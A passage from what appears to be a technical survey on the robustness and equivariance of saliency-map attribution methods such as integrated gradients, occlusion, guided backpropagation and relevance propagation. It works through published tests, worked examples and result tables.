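The shifted image x + m then equals s divided by the gradient, so multiplying it by the gradient gives s. In the example, giving credit only to the two empty pixels, with s = (4, 0, 0, 4), requires a shift of (2, −3, −1, 4). The shifted image is (2, 0, 0, 4), the bias becomes −3, and the output is still 5.

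Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the constant shift s. They limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 at each pixel so that the heatmap would show the digit as well as the cat. They designed the shift for input times gradient, but the cat also appeared in the heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation and from integrated gradients with both baselines.

The attack requires changing the network's biases as well as the image, so an outsider could not carry it out by altering a photograph alone. A person would notice a cat in the heatmap of a digit, but Kindermans and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where a misleading explanation would be harder to recognise.

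### Why PatternAttribution passed

PatternAttribution divides relevance by wᵢaᵢ instead of wᵢxᵢ. The vector a describes how the inputs to a unit vary together with its output y across the training data. For a linear unit,

a = cov[x, y] / (w·cov[x, y])

The covariance, cov, uses only deviations from the average. If a pixel has the values 0, 1 and 2 in three images, its deviations are −1, 0 and 1, and adding 10 to all three values doesn't change those deviations. The shift therefore cancels, whatever its pattern.

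The heatmap now depends on the training images as well as the network, so changing the data could alter the heatmap even if the network stayed the same. As with equivariance, passing the test does not make a heatmap faithful.

### Should the reference image shift too?

A defender of integrated gradients can object to the test's use of a zero baseline for both encodings. The method compares an image with a reference, and zero means black in one encoding and white in the other. The two heatmaps therefore show comparisons with different references, so there is no reason to expect them to agree.

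Tan (2022) raised a similar objection in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* and tested it. Tan considers it unfair that the black baseline adapts to the shift while the zero baseline stays fixed. When Tan added the same 0.5 to both the data and the zero baseline, the original heatmap returned.

This follows from the formula for integrated gradients. The second network satisfies f₂(z) = f₁(z − m). If both the image and the baseline move by m, every point on the line between them moves by m, and f₂ has the same gradient at each new point as f₁ had at the old one. The difference between image and baseline is unchanged, so the heatmap must be the same. In the checkerboard example, the baseline becomes (0, 1, 0, 1), the difference from the image is still (0, 3, 1, 0), and the heatmap is (0, 6, −1, 0).

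This argument holds for any pattern m, but Tan reports that moving the baseline did not restore the heatmap after a cross-shaped shift. To explain this, Tan plots the network's uncertainty for different input values and finds no matching stretch of the curve after the shift. These curves seem to cover only images filled with a single value, in which case they don't include a cross-shaped baseline and can't explain why the heatmap didn't return. The heatmap has to return if the biases fully absorb the shift, so another possible cause is that they did not. A convolutional filter has one bias for all positions, which cannot cancel a pattern that differs from place to place.

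So the reply works. The test shows that the output of integrated gradients means little without the baseline, not that the method is broken. Moving the baseline along with the data converts it from one encoding to another, but does not determine which baseline to start with.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that the network scores close to zero, such as a black image. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a black baseline, black pixels get almost no credit, even if they belong to the object, and questions whether any baseline suits all images. In particle physics, according to *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024), an all-zero baseline generally doesn't correspond to any physical object.

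Tan proposes the input for which the network is most uncertain between the classes. In Tan's version of the deletion test, a higher score means that replacing the pixels with positive scores removed more information from the image. These are the average scores:

| Baseline | Fully connected, MNIST | Convolutional, MNIST | ResNet18, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
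| White | 0.188 | 0.446 | 0.396 |
| Random noise (Gaussian) | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Most uncertain input | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random heatmap, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

A different baseline performs best in each column. The test also replaces the removed pixels with values from the most uncertain input, which may favour Tan's own proposal.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that researchers should report the reference along with the heatmap. That seems right, though it leaves the choice of reference to the researcher. For spatial shifts, the baseline must also be unchanged by the symmetry group.

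### Heatmaps under very small changes

Two other papers from the same period changed the image slightly and left the network alone. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured how fast a heatmap e can change near an image x:

L(x) = max ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

The maximum is over all images x′ within a small distance of x. If L is 5, moving from x to any of these images changes the heatmap by at most five times as much as it changes the image. L is a local version of the Lipschitz constant, a standard measure of how steeply a function can vary.

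The ring with the average absolute difference, from the section on scattering networks, shows how large L can get. Swapping the pixels with values 1 and 1.1 moved all the credit from one to the other, giving a ratio of 2.75. With values of 1 and 1.01, the ratio is about 25, and it grows without limit as the two values approach each other.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the worst nearby image with a limited number of trials, so their figures are estimates. On 100 MNIST digits, small changes significantly affected every method they tried. LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the results, was affected most. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, the search found an almost identical picture with a very different gradient map, although the network's probability only fell from 0.7308 to 0.7307. Comparing methods by L requires care, because doubling all the scores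 in a heatmap also doubles L.

They also asked whether an explanation should be more stable than the network it explains. They accept that an explanation used for debugging should include unstable influences, but think one used to understand what the network has learned about the world should leave them out. Leaving them out makes the explanation somewhat less faithful, since the network does use the features that the heatmap omits.

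Averaging can guarantee a limit on L. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that for SmoothGrad, L is at most the network's largest gradient divided by 2σ, where σ is the strength of the added noise.

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou deliberately searched for misleading images. They call an interpretation fragile if someone can make a picture that looks the same and gets the same label but has a substantially different heatmap. Their algorithm changed the pixels in up to 300 small steps, with a limit on the change to each pixel. One version lowered the scores of the most important pixels, another moved the heatmap's centre as far as possible, and a third concentrated the scores in a chosen region. In one photograph of a truck, the highlighted area moved to a cloud above the truck.

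They tested the first two versions on 512 ImageNet photographs and compared heatmaps by rank correlation and by how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed the same. Even random changes, which added or subtracted 8 at each pixel, left less than 30% of those pixels the same on average, though they did not substantially alter the overall shape of the heatmaps. The deliberate changes altered the heatmaps far more, and integrated gradients was the method they affected least.

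The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that sensitivity differs between them, so Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. For a small change δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ, where H is the table of second derivatives. A linear classifier has H = 0, so its gradient cannot be attacked this way. But even with a linear classifier, input times gradient fails the constant-shift test, in which the network's behaviour does not change.

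Neither paper tests spatial movement. Moving (0, 3, 1, 0) one place to the right changes it by √14, or about 3.7, which is more than the size of the image (√10, about 3.2) and far outside Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's radius of 0.1. Both papers also compare heatmaps pixel by pixel without moving them back first, so a heatmap that correctly followed the object would count as unstable.

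## Testing heatmaps on classifiers that are exactly invariant

The constant-shift test changed only how the pixels were encoded and kept the network's behaviour fixed. In 2023, Crabbé and van der Schaar applied the same idea to movements of the image itself. They used classifiers that are invariant to these movements by construction, so if a heatmap fails to follow the image, the attribution method is the cause.

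### The two scores

The equivariance score transforms the image in every way that the symmetry group G allows, computes a heatmap each time, and compares it with the moved original heatmap:

Equiv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), g e(x)]

The sum runs over all transformations g in the group, and |G| is their number. The invariance score leaves the original explanation where it was:

Inv(e, x) = (1/|G|) Σ s[e(gx), e(x)]

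The equivariance score is appropriate for heatmaps, and the invariance score is appropriate for explanations without positions. The similarity s is the cosine of the angle between two heatmaps a and b, s[a, b] = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). It is 1 if one heatmap is a positive multiple of the other and −1 if it is a negative multiple.

Suppose a heatmap for the ring of four pixels stays at (0, 9, 1, 0) however far the image shifts. Its invariance score is 1. Its equivariance score is 0.30, the average of the four similarities 1, 0.11, 0 and 0.11. The similarity of 1 comes from the shift by zero places, which also belongs to the group, so the average includes a 1 even for a heatmap that never moves.

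The cosine can also mislead when heatmaps are very sparse or have no negative values. If each heatmap marks a single pixel, the cosine is 0 whether the marks are one pixel apart or half the image apart. Heatmaps without negative values tend to have a positive cosine even when they are unrelated. For example, the absolute values of two large patches of independent Gaussian noise have a cosine of about 0.64.

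### How the gradient moves

Write the transformation as a matrix A, so the transformed image is Ax. For a shift on the ring, each row and column of A contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. The classifier is invariant, which means that f(Ax) = f(x) for every image x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x gives

Aᵀ ∇f(Ax) = ∇f(x), and therefore ∇f(Ax) = (Aᵀ)⁻¹ ∇f(x)

where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns swapped. If A is orthogonal, (Aᵀ)⁻¹ equals A, and the formula becomes ∇f(Ax) = A∇f(x). The plain gradient is then exactly equivariant. Shifts on a ring, quarter turns and reflections are all orthogonal.

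A gradient heatmap can fail to be equivariant even when the classifier is exactly invariant, as an example with two pixels shows. Let f(x) = x₁x₂, and let the transformation swap the pixels, then double the new first one and halve the new second one. Doing this twice restores the image, so the transformation and the identity form a group, and f is invariant under it. The image (1, 3) becomes (6, 0.5), and the output is 3 for both. The gradient changes from (3, 1) to (0.5, 6), but an equivariant heatmap would have changed to (2, 1.5), the result of applying the transformation to (3, 1).

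The derivation needs invariance for every image, or at least for all images close to x. The classifier g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄ is not invariant, although it gives 6 for both (0, 3, 1, 0) and its shifted copy. Equal outputs for this one image and its shifted copy do not constrain the classifier's gradient.

### Why the baseline matters

Integrated gradients multiply two quantities at each pixel, the distance from the baseline b and the average gradient on the way from b to x. Suppose the transformation leaves the baseline unchanged, so Ab = b. Then

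Ax − b = A(x − b)

b + t(Ax − b) = A(b + t(x − b))

The first line means that the distances move with the image. The second means that each point on the new path is a transformed point from the old path, so the gradients move too. If A only reorders the pixels, multiplying the distances by the gradients pixel by pixel gives the old heatmap in the new order, so the heatmap is equivariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar's proof also covers input times gradient and the sums that approximate the integral, so a coarse approximation does not break equivariance by itself.

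Because integrated gradients multiply the averaged gradient by the change in each pixel from the baseline, they may not be equivariant even when the transformation is orthogonal. For example, changing the sign of every pixel is orthogonal and leaves the sum of squares unchanged. The gradient for (0, 3, 1, 0) changes from (0, 6, 2, 0) to (0, −6, −2, 0), as equivariance requires. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give (0, 9, 1, 0) both times, because the pixel values and the gradients both change sign and their product stays the same. Equivariance would require (0, −9, −1, 0), but the integrated gradients seem more sensible here, since each pixel contributes as much to the output as before.

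The same two conditions apply to occlusion, but it needs no derivatives. The argument from the first section, that covering a pixel and shifting the image give the same picture in either order, holds only if the baseline has the same value at the pixel's old and new positions.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's proof covers occlusion of one pixel at a time, but in practice occlusion often uses larger patches on a fixed grid. On the ring, with the sum of squares as the classifier and black patches covering the first two and then the last two pixels, the heatmap for (0, 3, 1, 0) is (9, 9, 1, 1). Shifting the image by one place gives the heatmap (0, 0, 10, 10), whereas shifting the original heatmap gives (1, 9, 9, 1). The similarity between these two heatmaps is only 0.55, even though the classifier is exactly invariant and the baseline is black. Moving the patch one pixel at a time, including across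 the edge, solves this problem.

For shifts on a ring, a baseline meets the condition only if all its pixels have the same value. Here are integrated gradients for the sum of squares, where each pixel's score is its squared value minus the baseline's squared value:

| Baseline | Heatmap before the shift | Heatmap after a shift of one | Similarity, after moving the first heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
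| Black, (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 9, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 9, 1) | 1 |
| Grey, (1, 1, 1, 1) | (−1, 8, 0, −1) | (−1, −1, 8, 0) | 1 |
| Random, (2, 0, 0, 1) before and (2, 0, 3, 0) after | (−4, 9, 1, −1) | (−4, 0, 0, 1) | 0.12 |

In the last row, the second random baseline happens to be as bright as the brightest pixel of the image, so that pixel gets no credit. Black and grey both pass, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other. For quarter turns and reflections, more baselines pass, including a white square in the centre of a black image.

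Averaging over many random baselines can restore equivariance. If each baseline pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average heatmap for (0, 3, 1, 0) is (−0.5, 8.5, 0.5, −0.5), and it moves exactly with the image. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) gives a general definition of integrated gradients averaged over a distribution of baselines, and Sarpong and Commey describe Expected Gradients in the same way.

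Crabbé and van der Schaar remark that if integrated gradients is equivariant, so is Expected Gradients. This holds only if the transformation leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged, a condition they do not state. Independent random pixels meet this condition, but ordinary photographs do not meet it for rotations, because the sky is usually at the top. Even with a suitable distribution, a finite number of random baselines gives only approximate equivariance.

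The baseline can also move with the image, as it could in the constant-shift test. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use a moving baseline to prove equivariance for a version of integrated gradients that follows a curved path. The path adds the main structure of the image first and the fine detail later, ordering the components by their singular values, which measure how much each one contributes to the difference between image and baseline. Quarter turns and reflections, unlike an arbitrary shuffling of pixels, leave these values unchanged, so the whole path turns or reflects with the image.

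Kim and colleagues note that methods that adapt their path to the image do not automatically have this property. Checking for it requires knowing which transformations are relevant. Sarpong and Commey report that Blur IG, which starts from a blurred image instead of a black one, fails a symmetry axiom because its path is not equivariant under permutations. But that axiom, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, concerns any two interchangeable inputs, wherever they are in the image. Blurring mixes neighbouring pixels, so it does not commute with an arbitrary reordering. It does commute with cyclic shifts, so Blur IG should still pass a test that uses them.

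### Cyclic shifts of clothing

FashionMNIST contains 28 by 28 pixel greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes in ten classes. Crabbé and van der Schaar added a 10-pixel black margin to each side of every picture and shifted the picture by 0 to 9 pixels in each direction. The margin keeps the whole object inside the frame.

Their network has three convolutional layers that wrap around the edges. It skips no pixels and averages each final feature map over all positions before the last few layers. It therefore avoids subsampling, borders and position-dependent weights, which break invariance in ordinary networks. They computed the equivariance score exactly for each of 500 test images, using all 100 shifts.

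Gradient SHAP and feature permutation failed the test. Gradient SHAP resembles integrated gradients but samples its baselines and the points on the path at random. Feature permutation measures how the output changes when a pixel is replaced by the same pixel from another randomly chosen image. In five examples where Gradient SHAP failed, the similarity between the new heatmap and the moved original heatmap was between 0.06 and 0.21, although the classifier's output was the same.

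Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute both failures to random baselines, which fits the theory. But they write that they used an all-zero baseline wherever a method required one. If this applied to Gradient SHAP too, part of its failure must come from its other random choices. The practical advice would hardly change, because a method that gives a different heatmap each time it runs on the same image cannot be exactly equivariant.

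For heatmaps, they recommend using a baseline that the symmetry group leaves unchanged, with a method that preserves this property. They found the same pattern outside images, in tests with electrocardiograms, molecules, three-dimensional point clouds and film reviews.

### Rotated and reflected photographs

The other image experiments used CIFAR-100, which has 32 by 32 pixel photographs in 100 classes, and STL-10, which has 96 by 96 pixel photographs in ten classes. The networks contain rotated copies of their filters, which strongly favours invariance under rotations and reflections. The test again used 500 images from each collection.

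The main text lists rotations by 45°, 90°, 135°, 180°, 225° and 315°. It presumably omits 270° by mistake, since rotating by 180° and then by 90° produces it. The odd multiples of 45° are a more serious problem. They require interpolation, so they do not simply permute the pixels, and the guarantees for integrated gradients and occlusion do not apply.

According to the appendix, Crabbé and van der Schaar avoided such artefacts by evaluating only quarter turns and reflections on both collections. These eight transformations, which include leaving the image unchanged, all reorder the pixels exactly. The scores therefore provide no evidence about 45° rotations.

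They did not test occlusion or the other methods that replace pixels, because these require running the network once for every pixel. For STL-10, covering each of the 9,216 pixels in eight versions of 500 images would take about 37 million runs.

The scores for heatmaps dropped well below 1 on both collections. Crabbé and van der Schaar also applied the STL-10 networks to CINIC-10, which contains ImageNet photographs of similar objects, and found scores consistent with those on STL-10:

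| Method | Average equivariance score on CINIC-10 |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 |
| DeepLift | 0.85 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.81 |

DeepLift compares each unit's activation with its activation for a baseline image and passes the differences back to the pixels. In the five examples shown of DeepLift failing on STL-10, the similarity is between 0.66 and 0.72.

With a black baseline and quarter turns, integrated gradients are exactly equivariant for any exactly invariant network. Apart from rounding, their loss of 0.13 must therefore come from the network, which is only approximately invariant. Excluding the transformation that does nothing makes the loss slightly larger, as the other seven average 0.85. Gradient SHAP, despite its random choices, scores only 0.06 lower than integrated gradients.

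### When the network is only nearly invariant

The rotation networks can lose some of their built-in invariance during training. When Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked this, the predictions stayed almost invariant throughout, but the gradients became much less equivariant.

They saw something similar with shifts. For FashionMNIST and the electrocardiograms, they replaced averaging over positions with flattening, which gives each position its own weights. They trained one version on randomly shifted examples and another without shifts. The first became almost invariant, but its heatmaps still didn't move with the input. Flattening may not be the only cause, because the layer tables also list max-pooling in these versions. For FashionMNIST, however, the listed size of the flattened layer matches a network without pooling.

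This can happen because a small ripple in a function can have a steep slope. Add one to the sum of squares on the ring:

f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² + x₄² + 0.01 sin(1000(x₂ − x₃))

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it can change a derivative by 10. Here are the heatmaps for an image with two bright pixels, with black as the baseline and the sine in radians:

| | Before the shift | After a shift of one |
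|---|---|---|
| Image | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
| Output | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| Gradient | (0, 12, −8, 0) | (0, 5.6, −3.6, 2) |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 11, −9, 0) | (0, 0, 0.99, 1) |
| Occlusion, one pixel at a time | (0, 1.01, 0.99, 0) | (0, 0, 0.99, 1) |

When the original heatmap is moved by one place, the similarity is −0.59 for the gradient and 0.10 for integrated gradients. Completeness does not prevent the low similarity for integrated gradients, because it only requires the scores before the shift to sum to 2, as 11 and −9 do.

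Training on shifted images makes a network's outputs for those images more similar, but it does not directly limit how steeply the output changes between them. A real network's ripples are less regular than a sine wave. The example shows only that predictions can be nearly constant while gradients differ greatly.

Occlusion has some protection, as it did with scattering networks. If moving any image changes the output by at most δ, each occlusion score can change by at most 2δ. But covering a single pixel of a photograph may change the output by less than δ, so the whole heatmap could still change. Covering a larger patch usually changes the output more, which would make the bound more useful.

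The measure of "almost invariant" is also insensitive to some real changes in the output. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare the class probabilities by their cosine similarity. With two classes, if the first probability falls from 95% to 85%, the similarity is still 0.99. Some of the networks' predictions could therefore have changed noticeably while the invariance score stayed close to 1.

They advise against assuming that a small loss of invariance in the model causes an equally small loss of equivariance in the heatmap. A method that passes on an exactly invariant network may fail on a nearly invariant one. They still expect a faithful explanation of a nearly invariant model to score highly. The ripple makes this doubtful for gradients. The gradient (0, 12, −8, 0) correctly gives the function's slope at that image, and a more stable heatmap would describe the slope less accurately. But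 the occlusion scores, which move with the image, are more useful to a reader who wants to know which pixels the output relies on.

### Averaging, and explanations without positions

Crabbé and van der Schaar also prove that averaging makes any explanation invariant. The new explanation is the mean over all transformed copies of the image:

e_inv(x) = (1/|G|) Σ e(gx)

If we first apply another transformation h from the group to the image, the sum is over e(ghx). As g runs through the group, gh also equals each element exactly once, so the sum has the same terms in a different order and the mean does not change.

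Averaging heatmaps this way removes position information. On the ring, integrated gradients for the sum of squares would average to (2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5). Keeping the positions requires moving each heatmap back before averaging.

The formula also suits example-based explanations, which identify the training images that mattered for a prediction, and concept-based explanations, which report whether an image contains a concept such as "vehicle". Both should stay the same when the image moves. Example-based methods that use the network's loss do so automatically, and two of them scored 0.99 for invariance on CINIC-10. Methods that use internal activations are guaranteed to stay the same only if those activations are invariant. One method that compares activations scored 0.98 with an invariant layer and 0.64 with an equivariant one.

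On FashionMNIST and the electrocardiograms, averaging over more shifts made concept-based explanations steadily more invariant. Crabbé and van der Schaar recommend adding transformations only until the explanation is stable enough, and only if the model is invariant. They prefer methods that are invariant by design, because an averaged explanation describes the whole set of transformed images rather than the particular image.

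The proof also requires a complete group. The FashionMNIST shifts of 0 to 9 pixels, as described, do not form one, because two shifts of 5 pixels make a shift of 10, which is outside the set and does not wrap around into it on an image 48 pixels wide. This does not affect the equivariance results, since the network is invariant to every cyclic shift.

### What a high score leaves open

Crabbé and van der Schaar present their scores as one test among several, and the scores cannot replace a test of faithfulness. The theory also assumes that the model is at least approximately invariant and that the symmetry group is finite, which excludes rotations by arbitrary angles.

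The equivariance score overlaps only partly with an older measure, sensitivity, which is the largest change in a heatmap when each input value changes by at most 0.02. In a test on 1,000 electrocardiograms, using a network trained on shifted examples, more sensitive heatmaps tended to be less equivariant. The correlation was −0.62 for integrated gradients and between −0.23 and −0.48 for the other four methods. Even for integrated gradients, sensitivity accounts for less than 40% of the variation in equivariance.

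Equivariance can also create a problem when someone reports only the highest-scoring parts of a heatmap. On the ring, the image (1, 0, 1, 0) looks the same after a shift of two places, so an equivariant method must give both bright pixels the same score. Anyone reporting the single most important pixel then has to pick one arbitrarily. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*, studied this problem in networks that classify molecules, using 25 molecules with two interchangeable groups of atoms. Integrated gradients gave both groups equal scores, but in six molecules the ten highest-scoring bonds included only one of the groups, determined by the order in which the computer stored the bonds.

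Always breaking ties between equivalent parts by storage order gives the same report on every run, so the stability score is perfect. When Xu and colleagues broke ties at random instead, stability fell to 0.80, although the model's output supported either choice equally well in nearly all cases. They recommend reporting all interchangeable parts together. Exact symmetry is common in molecules but rare in photographs, so the problem matters less for image heatmaps.

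Some networks learn their symmetries from data. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) found that training on transformed examples usually makes a network's internal activations more consistent but does not guarantee that the network respects the symmetry. The paper's test compares the activations for original and transformed inputs, and it can be run without knowing how the activations should change. It could reveal differences inside a network whose outputs look invariant.

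Wróbel and colleagues use equivariance under small transformations as a criterion for heatmaps of vision transformers, whose predictions they describe as approximately invariant. This criterion calls for caution because gradients collapse in nearly invariant networks, so the part of a heatmap that does not move with the image may correctly describe the network.

Jiao and colleagues object that work of this kind treats the classifier as fixed, so it can expose or reduce inconsistent explanations but doesn't correct a classifier that relies on different evidence after a transformation. An exactly invariant classifier doesn't need that correction, so the objection applies only to the nearly invariant networks and ordinary ones.

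## Testing heatmaps on rotated, shifted and scaled photographs

Most classifiers in use are only roughly invariant, so moving a photograph may change the evidence they use. Tětková and Hansen therefore compared how stable the heatmap was with how stable the prediction was. They drew 500 photographs at random from ImageNet, kept those that the network classified correctly, and applied three colour changes (brightness, hue and saturation) and three spatial ones (rotation, shifting and scaling). They tested eight heatmap methods on three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, VGG16 and EfficientNetV2. They report detailed figures for ResNet-50 and similar tendencies for the other two.

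### Comparing the heatmap with the prediction

For each photograph, they made a series of versions, for instance rotated by equally spaced angles. This gives one curve for the probability of the correct label at each angle and another for the correlation between the new heatmap and the original one, rotated to match. They chose the range of angles so that the probability fell by at least 10% on average at one end.

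The stability of a curve is the area under it, as a share of the area under a curve that stays at 1. The correlation curve always starts at 1, because an unrotated photograph keeps its heatmap. The probability curve may start lower, so Tětková and Hansen raise it until it starts at 1 too. The score is then

S = stability of the heatmap / stability of the probability

If the correlation averages 0.2 over the range and the raised probability averages 0.95, S is about 0.21. Below 1, the heatmap is less stable than the prediction. These are the scores for ResNet-50 on 391 photographs:

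| Method | Rotation | Shift | Scaling | Brightness | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.127 | 0.246 | 0.122 | 0.468 | 0.354 | 0.442 |
| Input times gradient | 0.126 | 0.245 | 0.120 | 0.330 | 0.343 | 0.443 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.209 | 0.327 | 0.229 | 0.478 | 0.546 | 0.636 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.819 | 0.875 | 0.866 | 1.005 | 0.994 | 1.028 |
| Deconvolution | 0.434 | 0.449 | 0.437 | 0.975 | 0.975 | 1.014 |
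| Relevance propagation, z⁺ | 0.796 | 0.792 | 0.834 | 0.923 | 1.038 | 1.053 |
| Relevance propagation, γ | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.632 | 0.832 | 0.856 |
| Relevance propagation, α2β1 | 0.691 | 0.706 | 0.722 | 0.662 | 0.972 | 1.006 |

Deconvolution resembles guided backpropagation, but it doesn't block the signal at units that were inactive for the image. The variants of relevance propagation differ in the rule they apply to the convolutional layers. The z⁺ rule passes relevance only along positive contributions, the γ rule gives positive contributions extra weight, and the α2β1 rule counts them twice and subtracts the negative ones.

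On average, every method was less stable under the three spatial changes than under the three colour changes. The gradient's score fell from 0.468 for brightness to 0.127 for rotation, while guided backpropagation's score fell only from 1.005 to 0.819.

Part of the drop may come from the measurement. After a rotation, the computer must interpolate both the photograph and the old heatmap, and the correlation then compares the old heatmap with the new one pixel by pixel. Gradient heatmaps are finely speckled, so a misalignment of a single pixel can greatly reduce the correlation, whereas it would barely affect the correlation for a map of broad patches. The ratio S also compares a correlation with a probability, so a value of 1 doesn't mean that the evidence changed exactly as much as the prediction.

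Tětková and Hansen trained two versions of each network, one with only simple changes to its training images, such as random crops and horizontal flips, and one with a much wider range of changes. When image brightness changed, the heatmaps for the two versions of ResNet-50 were almost equally stable. They conclude that training on augmented data does not make heatmaps more stable, which agrees with Crabbé and van der Schaar's results for networks trained on shifted examples.

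### Why guided backpropagation is so stable

Tětková and Hansen also ran the pixel-flipping test. All three variants of relevance propagation scored high and were fairly stable. Guided backpropagation was the most stable method under every spatial change, but it scored poorly, which means that blacking out the pixels it ranked highest changed the prediction comparatively little.

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) showed in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. For example, take a patch of two pixels with values (3, 1) and eight filters that point in evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (−1, −1), (0, −1) and (1, −1). Only (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, and they add up to the patch itself, (3, 1). In general, the filters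 that respond to a patch point partly in its direction, and their components in other directions tend to cancel when the filters are added.

A heatmap for one class weights each of these filters by its connection to that class. Suppose the connections of the four active filters are 1, −1, 1 and −1 for "cat" and the opposite for "dog". Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones:

| | "Cat" | "Dog" |
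|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Cosine similarity of gradient and patch | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| Cosine similarity of guided backpropagation and patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |

The gradients for the two classes are opposites, as they should be, but both guided maps resemble the patch. Nie and colleagues prove that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided heatmap for any class approximately reproduces the image. Convolutional filters cover only small patches, so a moderate number of them is enough.

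In a trained network, the filters respond mainly to edges and other learned patterns. Patches without such patterns disappear from the map, leaving a partial copy of the picture. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, but the guided map stayed almost the same.

A heatmap that copies the picture moves with it, so we would expect guided backpropagation's high score in the rotation test even if its heatmaps had little to do with the prediction.

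### The edge detector

An edge detector is an extreme case. It marks where neighbouring pixels differ and uses no classifier, so its map would be the same for every classifier. If it records the absolute difference between each pixel and its left neighbour on the ring of four pixels, the image (0, 3, 1, 0) gives (0, 3, 2, 1). The shifted image (0, 0, 3, 1) gives (1, 0, 3, 2), which is the same map shifted by one place. The detector's equivariance score is 1 for every image.

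An edge map can even pass the pixel-flipping test. If the classifier is the sum of squares, the edge map ranks the bright pixel of (0, 3, 1, 0) first and the faint one second, which is the best possible order. The edge map fails the test only when the classifier relies on less conspicuous features. For example, the classifier g(x) = 2x₂ + 6x₄ ignores the bright pixel of (0, 0, 3, 1). The edge map ranks that pixel first, but blacking it out leaves the output at 6.

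Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that heatmaps from guided backpropagation and its variants most resembled the output of an edge detector. When they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed but the guided maps did not. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later found a bug in the code that had kept the guided maps identical even when the early layers were random. But their own test confirmed that randomising the last layer leaves these maps unchanged.

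*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the randomisation test needs to exclude confounding factors, and constructs tasks on which guided backpropagation and the plain gradient do equally well in a modified version of the test. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence than it first seemed. However, the panda experiment supports the same conclusion as the original test and doesn't depend on randomised weights.

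### Is relevance propagation any better?

Relevance propagation did well on both stability and pixel flipping, but Sixt and colleagues give reasons for caution. With the z⁺ rule, every unit hands down only positive shares of relevance. Suppose each layer has two units, and each unit passes three quarters of its relevance straight down and one quarter to the other side. For "cat" all the relevance starts on the left, and for "dog" on the right:

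| Layers passed | "Cat" | "Dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.75, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.75) |
| 2 | (0.625, 0.375) | (0.375, 0.625) |
| 5 | (0.516, 0.484) | (0.484, 0.516) |

After five layers the two heatmaps are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues prove that chains of non-negative shares converge in this way under mild conditions. When they applied the z⁺ rule to VGG-16, the maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one photograph were nearly the same. Negative shares can prevent this convergence. If each unit passed 1.5 down and −0.5 across, the difference between the classes would double at every layer.

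The variants in the table above use a different rule, ε, for the fully connected layers at the end of the network. Sixt and colleagues tested very similar combinations and found that, on VGG-16, the ε rule let the class change the strength of coarse areas but not the detail within them. The rule did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, the network in the table.

*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes an even clearer failure. Suppose a network's output is a + u − u, where a = 1 comes from the object and u = 5 from an irrelevant part of the image. The output is 1 and doesn't depend on u. The z⁺ rule ignores the negative contribution, so it gives a sixth of the relevance to the object and five sixths to the irrelevant part. In the paper, a construction of this kind in VGG19 moved nearly all the relevance to image regions that had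 no connection to the output.

Such a method can still do well at pixel flipping. Sixt and colleagues observe that ImageNet photographs contain only one class of object, which hides the lack of class sensitivity. Blacking out the dog lowers the probability of "dog" even if the map would have looked the same for "cat". *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a more favourable theory, in which relevance propagation and guided backpropagation both show the input information that passes through the active units, rather than a score for each pixel. This would account for both the good results in removal tests and the indifference to random weights. It does not explain why guided backpropagation did so much worse than relevance propagation in Tětková and Hansen's test.

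### Rewarding change as well as stability

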